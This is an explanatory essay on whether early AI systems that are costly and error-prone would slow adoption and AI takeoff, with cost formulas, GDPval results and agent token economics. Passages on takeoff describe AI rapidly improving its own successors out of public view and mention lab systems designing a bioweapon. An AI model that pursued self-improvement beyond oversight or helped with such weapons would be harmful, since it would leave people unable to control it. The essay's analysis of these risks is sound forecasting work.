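# Early AI systems as expensive and unreliable: what cost and error do to deployment and to the speed of takeoff

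## What is the argument, and who has made it?

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A takeoff is fast if it lasts weeks or months, and slow if it lasts years or decades. The difference matters because governments, firms and researchers can pass laws, retrain workers and learn from accidents over a decade, but can do very little of this in six weeks.

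One argument against a fast takeoff is that the first capable AI systems will be expensive to run and will make many mistakes, so employers will hand work over to them slowly and the world will have time to adjust.

Most of the systems at issue are agents, which are AI models that work on a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given date. Models read and write text in tokens, units of about three-quarters of an English word, and companies that sell access to models usually bill by the token. Inference means running a trained model. A developer can spread the cost of training over every later use, but each task adds its own inference cost, and an agent that takes several hundred steps on a job costs much more to run than a chatbot that answers one question.

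A common measure of error is the time horizon. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours fails at about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person two hours. Its 80% horizon, the length of task it completes four times in five, is shorter, and an employer will often care more about it.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no settled meaning. Roughly, it is AI that can do most of the work people can do. The writers discussed below disagree about whether it must also do that work at an affordable price.

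### The four premises

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. The first AI systems able to do general work cost a great deal to run.
2. They make many mistakes.
3. High cost and frequent error keep them from replacing people quickly.
4. If AI replaces people slowly, takeoff is slow.

Cost and error are measurable. Whether they keep people in their jobs is an economic question, since a system that fails one time in ten may still be worth having if its failures are easy to spot. Premise 4 is a different kind of claim, about where a takeoff happens, and it can be false even if premises 1 to 3 are all true.

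Suppose a system costs $1,000 an hour and fails at a third of its tasks. No insurance office would replace its clerks with it. The company that built it might run it day and night on research into the next system, because one good result can make up for many failures and the company's own staff can check the output. AI would then replace workers slowly across the economy, but takeoff could still be fast.

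The argument also depends on cost and error staying high for long enough. If the first systems become cheap enough for general use after only eighteen months, the world gains about eighteen months.

The premises come from several writers, who have defended one or two of them at length. Some accept that early systems will spread slowly but still expect a fast takeoff.

### Cost and error as barriers to replacement

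*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), an entry in a forecasting contest run by the foundation Open Philanthropy, makes a detailed case that running costs will be high. The contest defined AGI as a system that can do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer, then at the drug company GSK, and Sanders, then at OpenAI, list ten things that must happen for such a system to exist at scale by 2043. They estimate the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the estimates to get 0.4%. They consider cheap inference the least likely of the ten, at 16%, but even if it were certain, the other nine probabilities would still multiply to only about 2.5%.

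Their threshold is $25 for an hour's worth of human work. It covers inference, a share of training costs, and a robot body where the job needs one. They set it above what 90% of the world's workers earn so that the result would not depend on a minor disagreement about wages.

The 16% comes from a chain of estimates that begins with the brain's computation. Other forecasters had put this at around 10^15 operations per second, but Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put it between 10^20 and 10^21. About three of the extra powers of ten come from treating a real neuron as far more complex than an artificial one, and about two from counting the moments when a neuron computes but does not fire. They then price that much computation on Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, assuming that each chip performs about 10^15 useful operations per second and costs an optimistic $2.50 an hour. A system as demanding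 as a brain would need between 100,000 and a million chips, costing between $250,000 and $2.5 million an hour. They use $1 million as a round figure and estimate that costs must fall by a factor of about 100,000 to reach the threshold with room left for the costs of training and robots.

Better chips can close part of the gap. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give a 50% chance to a tenfold improvement in computation per dollar by 2043 and a 40% chance to a hundredfold one. The rest has to come from software that needs less computation than a brain, and they say they do not know how much it will need. They divide the possibilities into ten ranges, from less than a hundred-thousandth of a brain to more than 100,000 brains, and give each range a 10% chance. Combining the two distributions gives a set of possible futures, each with a probability and an hourly cost. The futures that cost less than $25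 an hour have a combined probability of 16%.

The 16% figure is fragile because several squares of the grid come out at exactly $25 an hour and are counted as failures. Counting them as successes would raise the total to about 25% and the joint probability to about 0.6%, which is still below the 1% in the paper's title. The even spread across ten ranges also reflects ignorance about how much computation AI will need, and the paper gives reasons why it could be more or less than the brain uses. Evolution had a very long time to make brains efficient, so the first human-built systems may be wasteful by comparison. But an AI call-centre worker doesn't need to run a visual cortex or a sense of smell.

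They say less about error. They write that getting AI to do something reliably is much harder than getting AI to do it at all, and their main example is the long run of failed forecasts about self-driving cars.

Their conclusion is about when cheap AGI will be widely used. They do not infer that takeoff would be slow, and one of their own remarks counts against that inference. They sort the catastrophes feared from AGI into two groups. In one, AI does ordinary work in bulk, and the amount it does depends on price. In the other, a superhuman system performs a single exceptional task, such as designing a weapon, and the cost per hour is irrelevant because the task only has to be done once. We can therefore infer little about the second group from a low probability of cheap AI labour.

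The effect of an early AI system depends on how fast its price falls as well as on its initial price. In *When We Forecast AGI, Do We Mean In The Lab Or In The Field?*, Newman (2023) asks what "having AGI" means. It could mean a single disembodied intelligence that fills a data centre and that its makers can barely operate, or a thousand affordable android workers delivered to a factory. He calls a human-level AGI at $1,000 an hour a laboratory curiosity and one at $1 an hour profoundly transformative, and he estimates that the fall from the first price to the second would take six years. Chips were giving about 27% more computation per dollar each year, and by one estimate algorithms doubled in efficiency every nine months, which together cut the cost of a given level of AI about tenfold every two years.

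Newman warns that the first AGI might cost more than $1,000 an hour and that either trend might stop. Still, applied to Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's figures, his rate of decline would bring a system that cost $1 million an hour in 2023 down to $25 in a little over nine years, well before 2043. The two calculations disagree sharply because Newman assumes software efficiency will keep improving steadily, while Allyn-Feuer and Sanders treat the final requirement as highly uncertain. An older paper, Shulman and Sandberg's *Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity* (2010), reverses premise 1 by considering a world in which cheap hardware is already plentiful when the software arrives, so the first systems can multiply immediately.

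Newman lists ten hills that AGI has to climb, including cost, chip supply, the ability to work without supervision, reliability, and adoption. He notes that self-driving cars show it can take many years to go from handling 99% of a job to handling all of it. He adds that for many jobs, a system that handles 99% is already useful if it fails gracefully. This is a weakness in premise 3. On adoption, he points out that many industries still relied on fax machines in 2023. He expects the move from laboratory to broad use to take years, and probably decades.

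He thinks some important effects could come before that transition is over. A few expert-level systems in a single laboratory might be enough to design a bioweapon. He leaves open whether AI would need thousands of workers or millions to speed up its own development. Only massive change to the whole economy needs many millions of instances, probably with bodies.

### From slow replacement to slow takeoff

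People who argue for a slow takeoff usually draw on *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018). In it, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, revisited some of the economist Robin Hanson's older arguments and added new ones, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. He measures takeoff by world output and calls it slow if the world economy doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year means 100%. At 3% a year, doubling takes more than two decades, so even a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense would be an unprecedented upheaval.

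Christiano's basic argument is that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one. That AI would already transform the world, with economic growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great. Chimpanzees are the obvious counterexample, because their brains are close to ours but they have had far less effect on the planet. Christiano replies that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas developers do optimise AI for it, so AI's usefulness should rise fairly steadily.

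Christiano's view conflicts with the argument from cost and error, although both predict a "slow takeoff". Premise 3, if true, makes his kind of slow takeoff less likely, because that kind requires the weaker systems to spread widely and earn a great deal, early enough to double the economy over four years. If they are so expensive and unreliable that few employers adopt them, that doubling may never happen, and the first large jump in output will come from much stronger systems, which is a fast takeoff by Christiano's measure.

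The puzzle is resolved by a distinction in Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* between capabilities takeoff, which is how quickly AI's abilities grow, and impact takeoff, which is how quickly its effects on the economy grow. Premise 4 links the two, so it holds only if something prevents abilities from growing quickly while the economic effects lag. For example, laboratories might be unable to pay for the next system until customers have paid for the last one.

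Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written on the dangers of AI, accepts that replacement will be slow, because of regulation and habit more than price, but still predicts a fast takeoff. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), which contains his comments on Christiano's essay and a conversation between the two, he says he expects world output to stay on trend until the world ends abruptly, partly because the economy absorbs new technology so slowly. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day achieves little, he says, when regulators and officials account for the rest of the wait, and self-driving software does not help if nobody lets the cars onto the road. Meanwhile, a developer might use a promising system internally on a dozen experiments and then have it design its own successor, with no effect on output until the end. He and Christiano disagree mainly about whether a system with 95% of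 the technology has anything like 95% of the effect. Christiano presumes that it roughly does when developers are optimising for effect. Yudkowsky calls this an invalid step and offers companies, cryptocurrencies and chimpanzees as counterexamples.

*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, a forum post, splits the economy into a part that AI drives and a part that it does not, and notes that even steady growth in the AI part can stay almost invisible in the total until late. A reply under the post, apparently by Christiano, works through the case in which AI is a perfect substitute for people and total output is AI output plus human output. If AI output triples every year, the economy first doubles in one year when AI output goes from 100% to 300% of human output, because the total then goes from two units to four. In the four years before that, AI output grew from almost nothing to 100%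 of human output, which is enough to double the total if human output also grew a little. Tripling each year is therefore about the boundary between slow and fast takeoff. If AI output instead grew tenfold each year, the first one-year doubling would begin when AI output was an eighth of human output, and the four years before it would have added only about 12% to the total, leaving human growth aside.

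In the reply, the author raises their probability of a fast takeoff, on the four-year definition, from 30% to between 40% and 50%. The author says complementarity could most easily restore the case for a slow one, since people and AI together may produce more than the sum of what each produces alone. If AI can do short tasks but not long ones, people are still needed to combine the short tasks into long ones, and output grows in step with how much work people can supervise. The author gives perhaps a 30% chance that this limit on task length would by itself make takeoff clearly slow. This kind of error does support the case for a slow takeoff, if it lasts and AI laboratories face it too.

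*AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes a fast takeoff even though its early AI systems are expensive and unreliable. Its agents in mid-2025 are impressive in theory but unreliable in practice, and people trade stories of tasks the agents have bungled. The best ones cost hundreds of dollars a month. Personal assistants that order food or sum a spreadsheet struggle to attract users. In early 2026, an imaginary company called OpenBrain has a model that resembles a scatterbrained employee who does well under careful management. Integration at the US Department of Defense is still slow late that year.

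None of this delays the takeoff in the scenario, because OpenBrain's own research drives it. Coding and research agents are already changing those professions in 2025, out of public view. By early 2026 they let the company improve its algorithms 50% faster than it could without them, and in January 2027 it withholds its newest model from the public and uses it for AI research. During 2027 AI goes from doing most of the job of an OpenBrain research engineer to surpassing all humans at all tasks. The scenario doesn't prove anything about how events will go, but someone can consistently believe that early agents are expensive and unreliable and expect a fast takeoff within two years.

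"Expensive" also means a much lower price here than it does for Allyn-Feuer and Sanders. A few hundred dollars a month is a lot for a software subscription but very little compared with a salary, whereas almost no employer could pay $1 million an hour. Early agents that are expensive only in the first sense don't satisfy premise 1 in a form that would keep people in their jobs. The AI Futures Project is also unsure about speed. It offers the events of 2027 as roughly its median guess and thinks they could plausibly happen up to about five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from some ten weeks to five years.

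## When does an AI system cost less than the person it would replace?

An employer deciding whether to give a task to an AI system has to compare the cost of checking for mistakes and the cost of the mistakes nobody finds, as well as the wage and the computing bill. People and AI systems both make mistakes, and the ones that go unnoticed can cost far more than the work itself.

### The break-even formula

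Let H be what the employer pays a person to do the task once, e the chance that the person gets it wrong and nobody notices, and L the loss when a wrong result goes into use. Averaged over many such tasks, the person costs

C_H = H + eL

The AI route has more steps. The employer pays c to run the system and v for someone to check the result. With probability p the result is good and there is nothing more to pay. Otherwise the attempt has failed. The checker catches a share d of the failures, and a person then does the task from scratch at a cost of C_H. The rest are undetected failures, meaning wrong results that pass the check and go into use, and each of them costs L. The average cost is therefore

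C_AI = c + v + (1 − p)[d C_H + (1 − d)L]

The simplest case is the one where the checker catches every failure and people make no costly errors, so that d = 1 and e = 0. The loss L then drops out, and the AI route costs c + v + (1 − p)H against H for the person. Taking (1 − p)H from both sides leaves

c + v < pH

Trying an AI system before a person saves money exactly when running the system and checking its work cost less than the person's pay multiplied by the system's success rate. A system that fails half the time is still worth trying on a $200 job if running and checking it cost less than $100. So frequent failure keeps people in their jobs when failures are hard to spot, or when looking for them costs nearly as much as doing the work, but not by itself.

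Suppose a person does a job for $200 and gets it wrong 1% of the time. The AI system costs $10 to run and $30 to check, it succeeds 80% of the time, and the checker catches 90% of its failures. If an undetected mistake costs $2,000, the person costs an average of $220, which is $200 plus 1% of $2,000. Each AI failure costs an average of $398, because 90% of the time someone redoes the job for $220 and 10% of the time the mistake goes undetected and costs $2,000. The system fails on one job in five, so failures add about $80 per job to the $40 for running and checking. The total is about $120, a little over half the cost of the person.

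If the same mistake costs $20,000, the result reverses.

| Case | Person | AI attempt with a check |
|---|---|---|
| Undetected mistake costs $2,000 | $220 | $120 |
| Undetected mistake costs $20,000 | $400 | $512 |
| The same, with free computing | $400 | $502 |
| The same, with computing at $10 and a success rate of 85% | $400 | $394 |
| The same, with a success rate of 80% and a checker who catches 95% | $400 | $316 |

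Making computing free would save $10, while raising reliability by five percentage points would save $118 and bring the cost of using the AI just below the cost of the person. A better checker would save more than either change. Even if catching 95% of failures instead of 90% doubled the cost of the check to $60, using the AI would cost $346.

The AI route lets a wrong result through about 2.2% of the time, against 1% for the person, so any increase in L raises its expected cost more than twice as much. The two routes cost the same when a mistake costs about $10,500, and even if computing were free, that figure would rise only to about $11,400. If the AI's success rate were above roughly 91%, the AI route would let through fewer wrong results than the human one and would be cheaper however much a mistake cost.

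Whether AI is worth using depends on its running cost when the task is cheap, and on its reliability when mistakes are expensive. Suppose a person answers a customer enquiry for $5, a mistake costs $20, and the error rates are unchanged. With the cost of errors included, the person costs $5.20, while an AI attempt that costs $4 to run and 50 cents to check comes to $5.84, so it isn't worth making. Cutting the running cost to 40 cents lowers the AI total to $2.24.

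The formula simplifies by assuming that the checker never rejects good work and that the employer gives up after one attempt. It also treats an AI system's mistake as no more costly than a person's, though a customer or a court may judge the AI system's mistake more harshly.

### GDPval

OpenAI measured a version of this comparison with the test described in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). The company took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and selected 44 mostly digital occupations with the largest total pay, including lawyers, nurses and film editors. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request and often files to work from. The products include legal briefs, engineering blueprints and nursing care plans (OpenAI, *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks*,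 2025). An expert needs about seven hours for a typical task.

For a public subset of 220 tasks, professionals compared unlabeled work from AI models and from a human expert in their own occupation. A comparison took a grader more than an hour. Graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time, and the blinding was imperfect because work from xAI's model Grok sometimes included the model's name.

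Patwardhan and colleagues then calculated the cost if an expert tried the model once, reviewed the result, and did the job personally if the result fell short. The total is the model's running cost, plus the cost of the review, plus (1 − w) times the cost of the human work, where w is the share of comparisons in which graders preferred the model's work. This is the formula above with d = 1 and e = 0. The human work took 404 minutes on average and cost $361, and the review took 109 minutes and cost $86. Ignoring running costs, trying the model first therefore saves money only if w is more than 86/361, or about 24%.

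| Model | Win rate | Times cheaper, ignoring review and failures | Times cheaper, with review and redoing | Times faster, with review and redoing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 5,172 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1,265 | 1.06 | 1.02 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 480 | 1.13 | 1.08 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 474 | 1.18 | 1.12 |

GPT-4o was thousands of times cheaper than an expert but still made the work more expensive, because the expert spent nearly two hours reviewing results that usually had to be discarded. GPT-5's results were usable more than 24% of the time, the rate needed to cover the cost of review, and it saved about three-quarters of an hour on a job of nearly seven hours. Running it works out at about 76 cents a task, compared with $86 for the expert's review, so free computing would have changed almost nothing. The review also limits what any model can save. As long as it costs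 $86 a task, even a free model whose results were always usable would cut the cost of the work only by a factor of 4.2.

The calculation counts a result as a failure unless graders preferred it to an experienced professional's work, but employers accept plenty of work that falls short of that standard. When other experts rated GPT-5's losing results, they most often judged the work acceptable but weaker than the human version, and they called only about 29% of those results bad or catastrophic. If an employer rejected only those, at most about 18% of all GPT-5's results would need redoing, and the average cost would fall from $306 to about $150.

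The calculation also understates the cost of using the models, because it assumes that the reviewer catches every failure. Experts classed about 3% of GPT-5's losing results as catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and recommendations to commit fraud. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that they left out the cost of such mistakes, which could easily matter more than anything they included. GPT-5 saved about $55 a task. If reviewers missed one catastrophic result in ten, about one task in 550 would have a catastrophic result that went undetected, and an average loss of around $30,000 from each would wipe out the saving. The calculation also understates the cost of using a person, because it leaves out human failures and the time that supervisors spend reviewing people's work.

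Scores have risen considerably since then. In the original paper, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied in 47.6% of comparisons. A 2026 conference poster on *GDPval* by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues put the top model at roughly 74%. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures count ties as well as wins, so they aren't comparable with the win rates in the table. But if an employer accepts ties and review still costs $86, a model that scores 84.9% would lower the average cost of a task to about $141 before running costs, with review making up about 60% of that.

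OpenAI has since moved to GDPval v2, an internal successor with longer projects from fields such as consulting and finance. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), the company launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new model scored 6.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on GDPval v2 while using 22% fewer output tokens.

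OpenAI sells the models it is testing, so outside checks are useful. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, runs its own adaptation of GDPval. In September it found GPT-6 Astra about 45 Elo points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which means the older model would win about 56% of direct comparisons. The newer model took 24 turns per task, while the older one took 45. Taking fewer turns tends to lower c, but it may also have lowered p.

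Some of the models' success on GDPval may come from how their output looks. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 won only 14% of the time on plain text but 48% on PowerPoint files, which suggests that neat layout sways graders. Patwardhan and colleagues caution that plain text also tends to come from different occupations and kinds of task, so those differences may explain part of the gap.

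A bigger difference from real work is that GDPval's prompts include everything the model needs to know. Employees often have to work out what the task is, which files matter and whom to ask. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse.

Models score much lower on tests that require them to find their own context. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis introduced AA-Briefcase, which sets multi-week projects among thousands of emails, chat messages and data files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that the best model, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on 3% of tasks, at a cost of more than $31 a task. In November 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis released GDPx, a test in which models work inside simulated workplaces, usually for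 up to eight hours. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* reports that the best model completed 12% of the work and that nearly every model scored zero in finance and law.

Using 3% as p in the formula would be wrong, because a report that misses one criterion may still save its reader days of work, and an employer would fix it rather than start again. The more worrying finding from AA-Briefcase is that stronger models meet the obvious requirements but miss details that only emerge from putting several sources together, whereas weaker models overlook files or produce something plainly unusable. A reviewer has to know the sources well to notice the missing details, so as p rises, d may fall or v may rise.

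### The cost of building the system

GDPval also assumes that the AI system is ready to use, so the expert types a request and waits. Many uses need engineering first. If an employer spends F on building or adapting a system and then uses it for N tasks, that adds F/N to the cost of each task. The project saves money only if N is greater than F divided by the saving per task before counting F.

In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) estimated which tasks a firm would save money by automating with computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images, at the prices of the time. Earlier studies had covered which tasks AI could conceivably do. Svanberg and colleagues found 420 tasks in a US Department of Labor database of occupations that a vision system might take over, such as checking that a tray holds all the required items. They surveyed people who knew the work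 about how accurate a system would have to be, estimated the cost of reaching that accuracy, and compared the total over five years with what firms of different sizes pay people for the same task.

The study assumes engineering costs of $1,765,000 to build a system and $242,840 a year to maintain it. Its example is a bakery with five bakers, each earning $48,000 a year. Checking ingredients for spoilage is about 6% of a baker's work, so a camera that did it perfectly would save the bakery about $14,000 a year. Maintenance alone would cost 17 times as much. With future years discounted at 5%, as in the study, a firm would need about 220 such bakers to recover the engineering costs in five years, before paying for any data. The same costs would also be prohibitive for the $200 job above. If a mistake costs $2,000, using AI saves about $100 each time, so the firm would have to do the job nearly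 29,000 times to recover them.

Svanberg and colleagues found that visual tasks accounted for 1.6% of pay in US businesses outside farming, and that firms could profitably automate 23% of that, or 0.4% of all pay. Running costs had almost no effect on this result, since they put computing costs at about 40 cents per hour of human work replaced and regarded that as an upper limit. Profitability depended mainly on scale, and even a firm with 5,000 employees, larger than 99.9% of US firms, could profitably automate less than a tenth of its visual work.

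They found that with free data, free computing and a small engineering team, the share of visual work worth automating rose from 23% to 49%. If a single system for each task could serve the whole economy, the share rose to 88%. They doubted that this would happen soon, because a supplier would have to win over thousands of firms, many firms would not share their images, and a system that reads X-rays for broken bones may not be able to find cancer in an ultrasound scan. In their simulation of falling costs, half of the visual work would be worth automating by 2026 if the total cost of a system halved every year. If the cost fell by 10% a year, the share would still be below half in 2042. They concluded that AI would displace workers gradually, leaving time for retraining.

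That conclusion is close to premise 3 of the argument against a fast takeoff, and it comes with a proper cost model. But the obstacle in the model is the cost of building a separate system for each task, while running costs and errors play little part. The model accounts for error only by requiring the system to be as accurate as an acceptable worker, and it adds no separate cost for rare, ruinous mistakes. The engineering figures come from a single case study of a project that forecast time series rather than reading images. For the roughly 40% of tasks that need more than 95% accuracy, the cost of reaching the required accuracy is an extrapolation.

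The largest omission, seen from 2026, is the general-purpose model that can do a task without being trained for it. Svanberg and colleagues thought it unlikely that such models would kill off specialised ones entirely, though they acknowledged that language carries over between settings far better than images do. An office that tries a chatbot on a memo spends almost nothing on F. A firm that wants an agent to work with its own records and software still has to pay to fit a general model to that particular use, which Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* calls the last mile. The 23% therefore describes vision systems built one task at a time and is not an estimate for today's agents.

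Several of the same researchers have since dropped the assumption that a system must match the worker. In the model in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), a firm chooses how accurate a system to pay for, and people do the rest of the work. Good accuracy is fairly cheap, but going from good to nearly perfect can cost orders of magnitude more, so the cheapest choice is often a less accurate system that leaves some of the work to people. The researchers find that individual firms would benefit from automating work that accounts for about 11% of the pay for visual tasks, mostly by handing part of a task to the system. The 11% and the 23% come from different models, so the lower figure does not mean that automation became less attractive after 2024.

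Li and colleagues expect this division of work to last in many jobs, even as falling costs make more tasks worth automating. But when firms share a system that can do the same task for all of them, each bears only a small part of the development cost, and higher accuracy becomes worth paying for. Firms that adopt such a system typically automate the large majority of the task and leave the rest to people.

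## What does an agent cost to run, and how fast does the price fall?

GPT-5 cost about 76 cents per task on GDPval, while the best model on AA-Briefcase in June 2026 cost more than $31. The models and tasks differ, and on AA-Briefcase a model also has to search for its material over many steps.

### Why agents use so many tokens

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, counted the tokens that eight frontier models used on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from open-source software. Agents fixing the bugs used about 1,000 times as many tokens as models that only reasoned or chatted about code. Most of the cost came from input tokens, the text a model reads, as Smith (2026) explains in *How are AI agents spending your tokens?* Smith wrote this summary for the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, whose director co-wrote the paper.

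Agents read so much because a model retains nothing between steps. The software around it has to resend the whole record of the job each time. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens to the record, half written by the model and half returned by its tools. After 100 steps the record is 100,000 tokens long, but the model has read 1,000 tokens, then 2,000, then 3,000 and so on, for a total of 5.05 million. In general, n steps that each add k tokens require kn(n + 1)/2 tokens of reading, so a job with twice as many steps requires about four times as much reading.

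Anthropic charged $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At those prices, the reading in this example costs about $15 and the writing 75 cents. Providers usually charge much less for text that the model has just read. If re-reading costs a tenth of the full price, the bill drops from about $16 to about $2.50, so using a thousand times the tokens can cost less than a thousand times as much.

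The bill is also hard to predict. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* found that two runs of the same task could differ 30-fold in the tokens they used. An employer who tests an agent on a few jobs may therefore misjudge what it will cost on the next few hundred.

### Hourly costs on METR's chart

An agent's cost can be compared with a person's by using its human-equivalent hourly cost, which is the cost of running the agent on a task divided by the hours a skilled person would need for it. If an agent costs $6 to run on a job that takes an engineer three hours, its human-equivalent cost is $2 an hour, however long the agent itself takes.

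In December 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord asked how this cost was changing, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* Time horizons had grown exponentially for seven years, but over the same period models had grown about 4,000-fold in size and used about 100,000 times as many tokens per task. Developers had also made models far more efficient, so outsiders could not tell how the cost of an hour's work had changed. If costs had grown faster than time horizons, the best agents were becoming less competitive with people even as their abilities improved, whereas slower growth in costs would mean agents were becoming cheaper relative to people.

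METR, the research organisation that measures time horizons, could not settle the matter by giving Ord its spending figures. Its headline numbers measure the best a model can do at any price, so METR keeps paying for more computing until the results stop improving. It sometimes stops soon after that point and sometimes long after, so its total spending is a poor guide to how much the performance required.

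Ord turned to a chart that METR had published with its evaluation of GPT-5. It plots the horizon that each model reaches against the money spent per task, with both axes on logarithmic scales. If a model reaches a horizon of h hours at a cost of C dollars, its hourly cost is r = C/h, so

log h = log C − log r

All points with the same hourly cost therefore lie on a straight line with a slope of 1, and lines for lower hourly costs are further to the left. For each model, Ord drew the leftmost such line that touched the model's curve. The model's hourly cost is lowest at the point where they touch, which he calls its sweet spot. Before the sweet spot, a 10% increase in spending lengthens the horizon by more than 10%. After it, the same increase adds less and less, until the curve flattens into a plateau. Ord placed the start of the plateau where a 10% increase in cost adds only 1% to the horizon,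 and he acknowledges that any cut-off is somewhat arbitrary.

| Worker | Lower hourly cost | Higher hourly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Human software engineer | $120 | |
| Grok 4 | $0.40 at its cheapest | $13 at the start of its plateau |
| GPT-5 | $13 on 45-minute tasks | $120 on 2-hour tasks |
| o3 | $40 at its cheapest | $350 at its full horizon of 1.5 hours |

The hourly cost at the sweet spot ranged from 40 cents for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for o3. Pushing a model towards the limit of its ability cost much more. By these figures, GPT-5 would cost about $10 on a 45-minute task and $240 on a two-hour one, roughly 25 times as much for a task less than three times as long. A task at o3's full horizon would cost $525, compared with $180 for an engineer, and o3 would fail half the time.

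Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, both at the sweet spot and at the start of the plateau. Ord considers this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. If they are, the headline trend shows what agents can do when cost is ignored, and their use in ordinary business will increasingly lag behind it.

Ord gives several reasons for caution. METR estimated the costs of o3 and GPT-5 from those of o1, an older OpenAI model, and he suspects the true costs are several times lower. This affects his two most expensive examples, so he advises against relying on the finding that they cost as much as people. The chart covers only a few models, and some of them give their answer only at the last permitted moment, which makes the end of the curve hard to read. He also did not plot hourly cost against release date or calculate a trend.

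### Longer tasks and heavier spending

The forum post *Distinguish between inference scaling and larger tasks use...* gives two reasons an agent's bill can rise. The agent may be doing work that would take a person longer, or it may be spending more relative to what a person would cost for the same work. Suppose last year's agent spent $5 on a job that would take a person one hour. If this year's agent spends $20 on a four-hour job, it still costs $5 per hour of human work. If it spends $20 on the one-hour job because it thinks for longer, its hourly cost has quadrupled, and AI has become more expensive compared with a person.

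A later forum post, *AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting...*, tries to separate the two with METR's data on individual tasks. For each model, the post selects the tasks the model completed that were between 0.79 and 1.29 times as long as the model's 50% horizon. It then estimates the running cost from the number of tokens and divides it by the cost of the human work. By this estimate, recent frontier models cost about 3% as much as the human work, or $3.60 for an hour of work by someone who earns $120 an hour, with no upward trend in the percentage from one model to the next.

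The gap between that figure and Ord's comes largely from how METR built the chart. The cost axis shows the most a model may spend on any one task, and METR counts a run as a failure if the model reaches that limit before finishing. To reach a 50% horizon of about an hour and a half, a model has to succeed at some much longer tasks, so the limit has to be high enough to cover them. Ord's method takes a limit set by a four-hour task and divides it by a horizon of 1.6 hours. In the author's data, GPT-5 spent a median of $1.29 on the one- to two-hour tasks it completed, while Ord's method needs a limit of more than $10 to reach a horizon in that range. Across models, the author finds that the method overstates the hourly cost by a factor of 9 to 64.

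This objection to the level of Ord's figures is convincing, because a spending limit can be higher than the amount actually spent. It also weakens his trend, because an error that varies so much between models can easily create an apparent trend.

The 3% figure counts only successful attempts, and models may succeed mostly at the cheaper tasks of any given length. An employer also has to pay for the failures. When the author included them, the median barely changed for most models but rose for o1-preview, o1 and o3, whose failed attempts are also expensive. The author also assumed an equal split between input and output tokens, because the data did not separate them. If agents mostly read, as Bai and colleagues found, that assumption overstates the models' cost.

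*AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting...* also includes a test that does not depend on average cost. It recalculates the horizons, counting a task as completed only if the model also stayed below a spending limit. With no limit, the 50% horizon had doubled about every three months since 2024. It doubled at almost the same rate under limits as low as 1/32 of human cost. If rising spending per hour of work had driven the progress, tight limits should have slowed it considerably.

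If a check catches every failure, an employer breaks even on an agent at its 50% horizon when running and checking it cost half the person's wage. Running it costs only 3% of the wage, which leaves 47% for checking. Premise 1, that the first general systems will be expensive, could still be true, because the best agents of 2025 and early 2026 were not general replacements for people. The person who made the 3% estimate accepts that the first human-level systems may cost more than human labour, but expects cheap ones soon afterwards.

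### Company bills in 2026

Several large companies spent more on agents in 2026 than they had planned. According to the blog post *Where do your tokens go* (2026), which relays earlier reports, Uber's chief technology officer disclosed that the company had spent its entire annual AI budget on coding agents in four months. Microsoft's Experiences and Devices division reportedly told its engineers to stop using Anthropic's Claude Code by June, after costs reached about $2,000 per engineer per month and exhausted the annual budget early.

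The total bill is the price per job times the number of jobs, so it can rise even as the price falls. Suppose a firm budgets $10,000 for 1,000 jobs at $10 each. If the price halves but engineers like the agent enough to give it 6,000 jobs, the firm spends $30,000, three times its budget. Uber also spent at three times its planned rate, using a year's money in four months. The company misjudged how much its engineers would use the agents or what each use would cost, but the overspending alone doesn't show which.

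At Ord's rate of $120 an hour, an engineer working 160 hours a month costs $19,200, so the Microsoft figure of $2,000 is about a tenth of an engineer's pay. The agent would pay for itself if it saved each engineer about 17 hours a month. The bill doesn't show whether it did, because heavy use can be wasteful.

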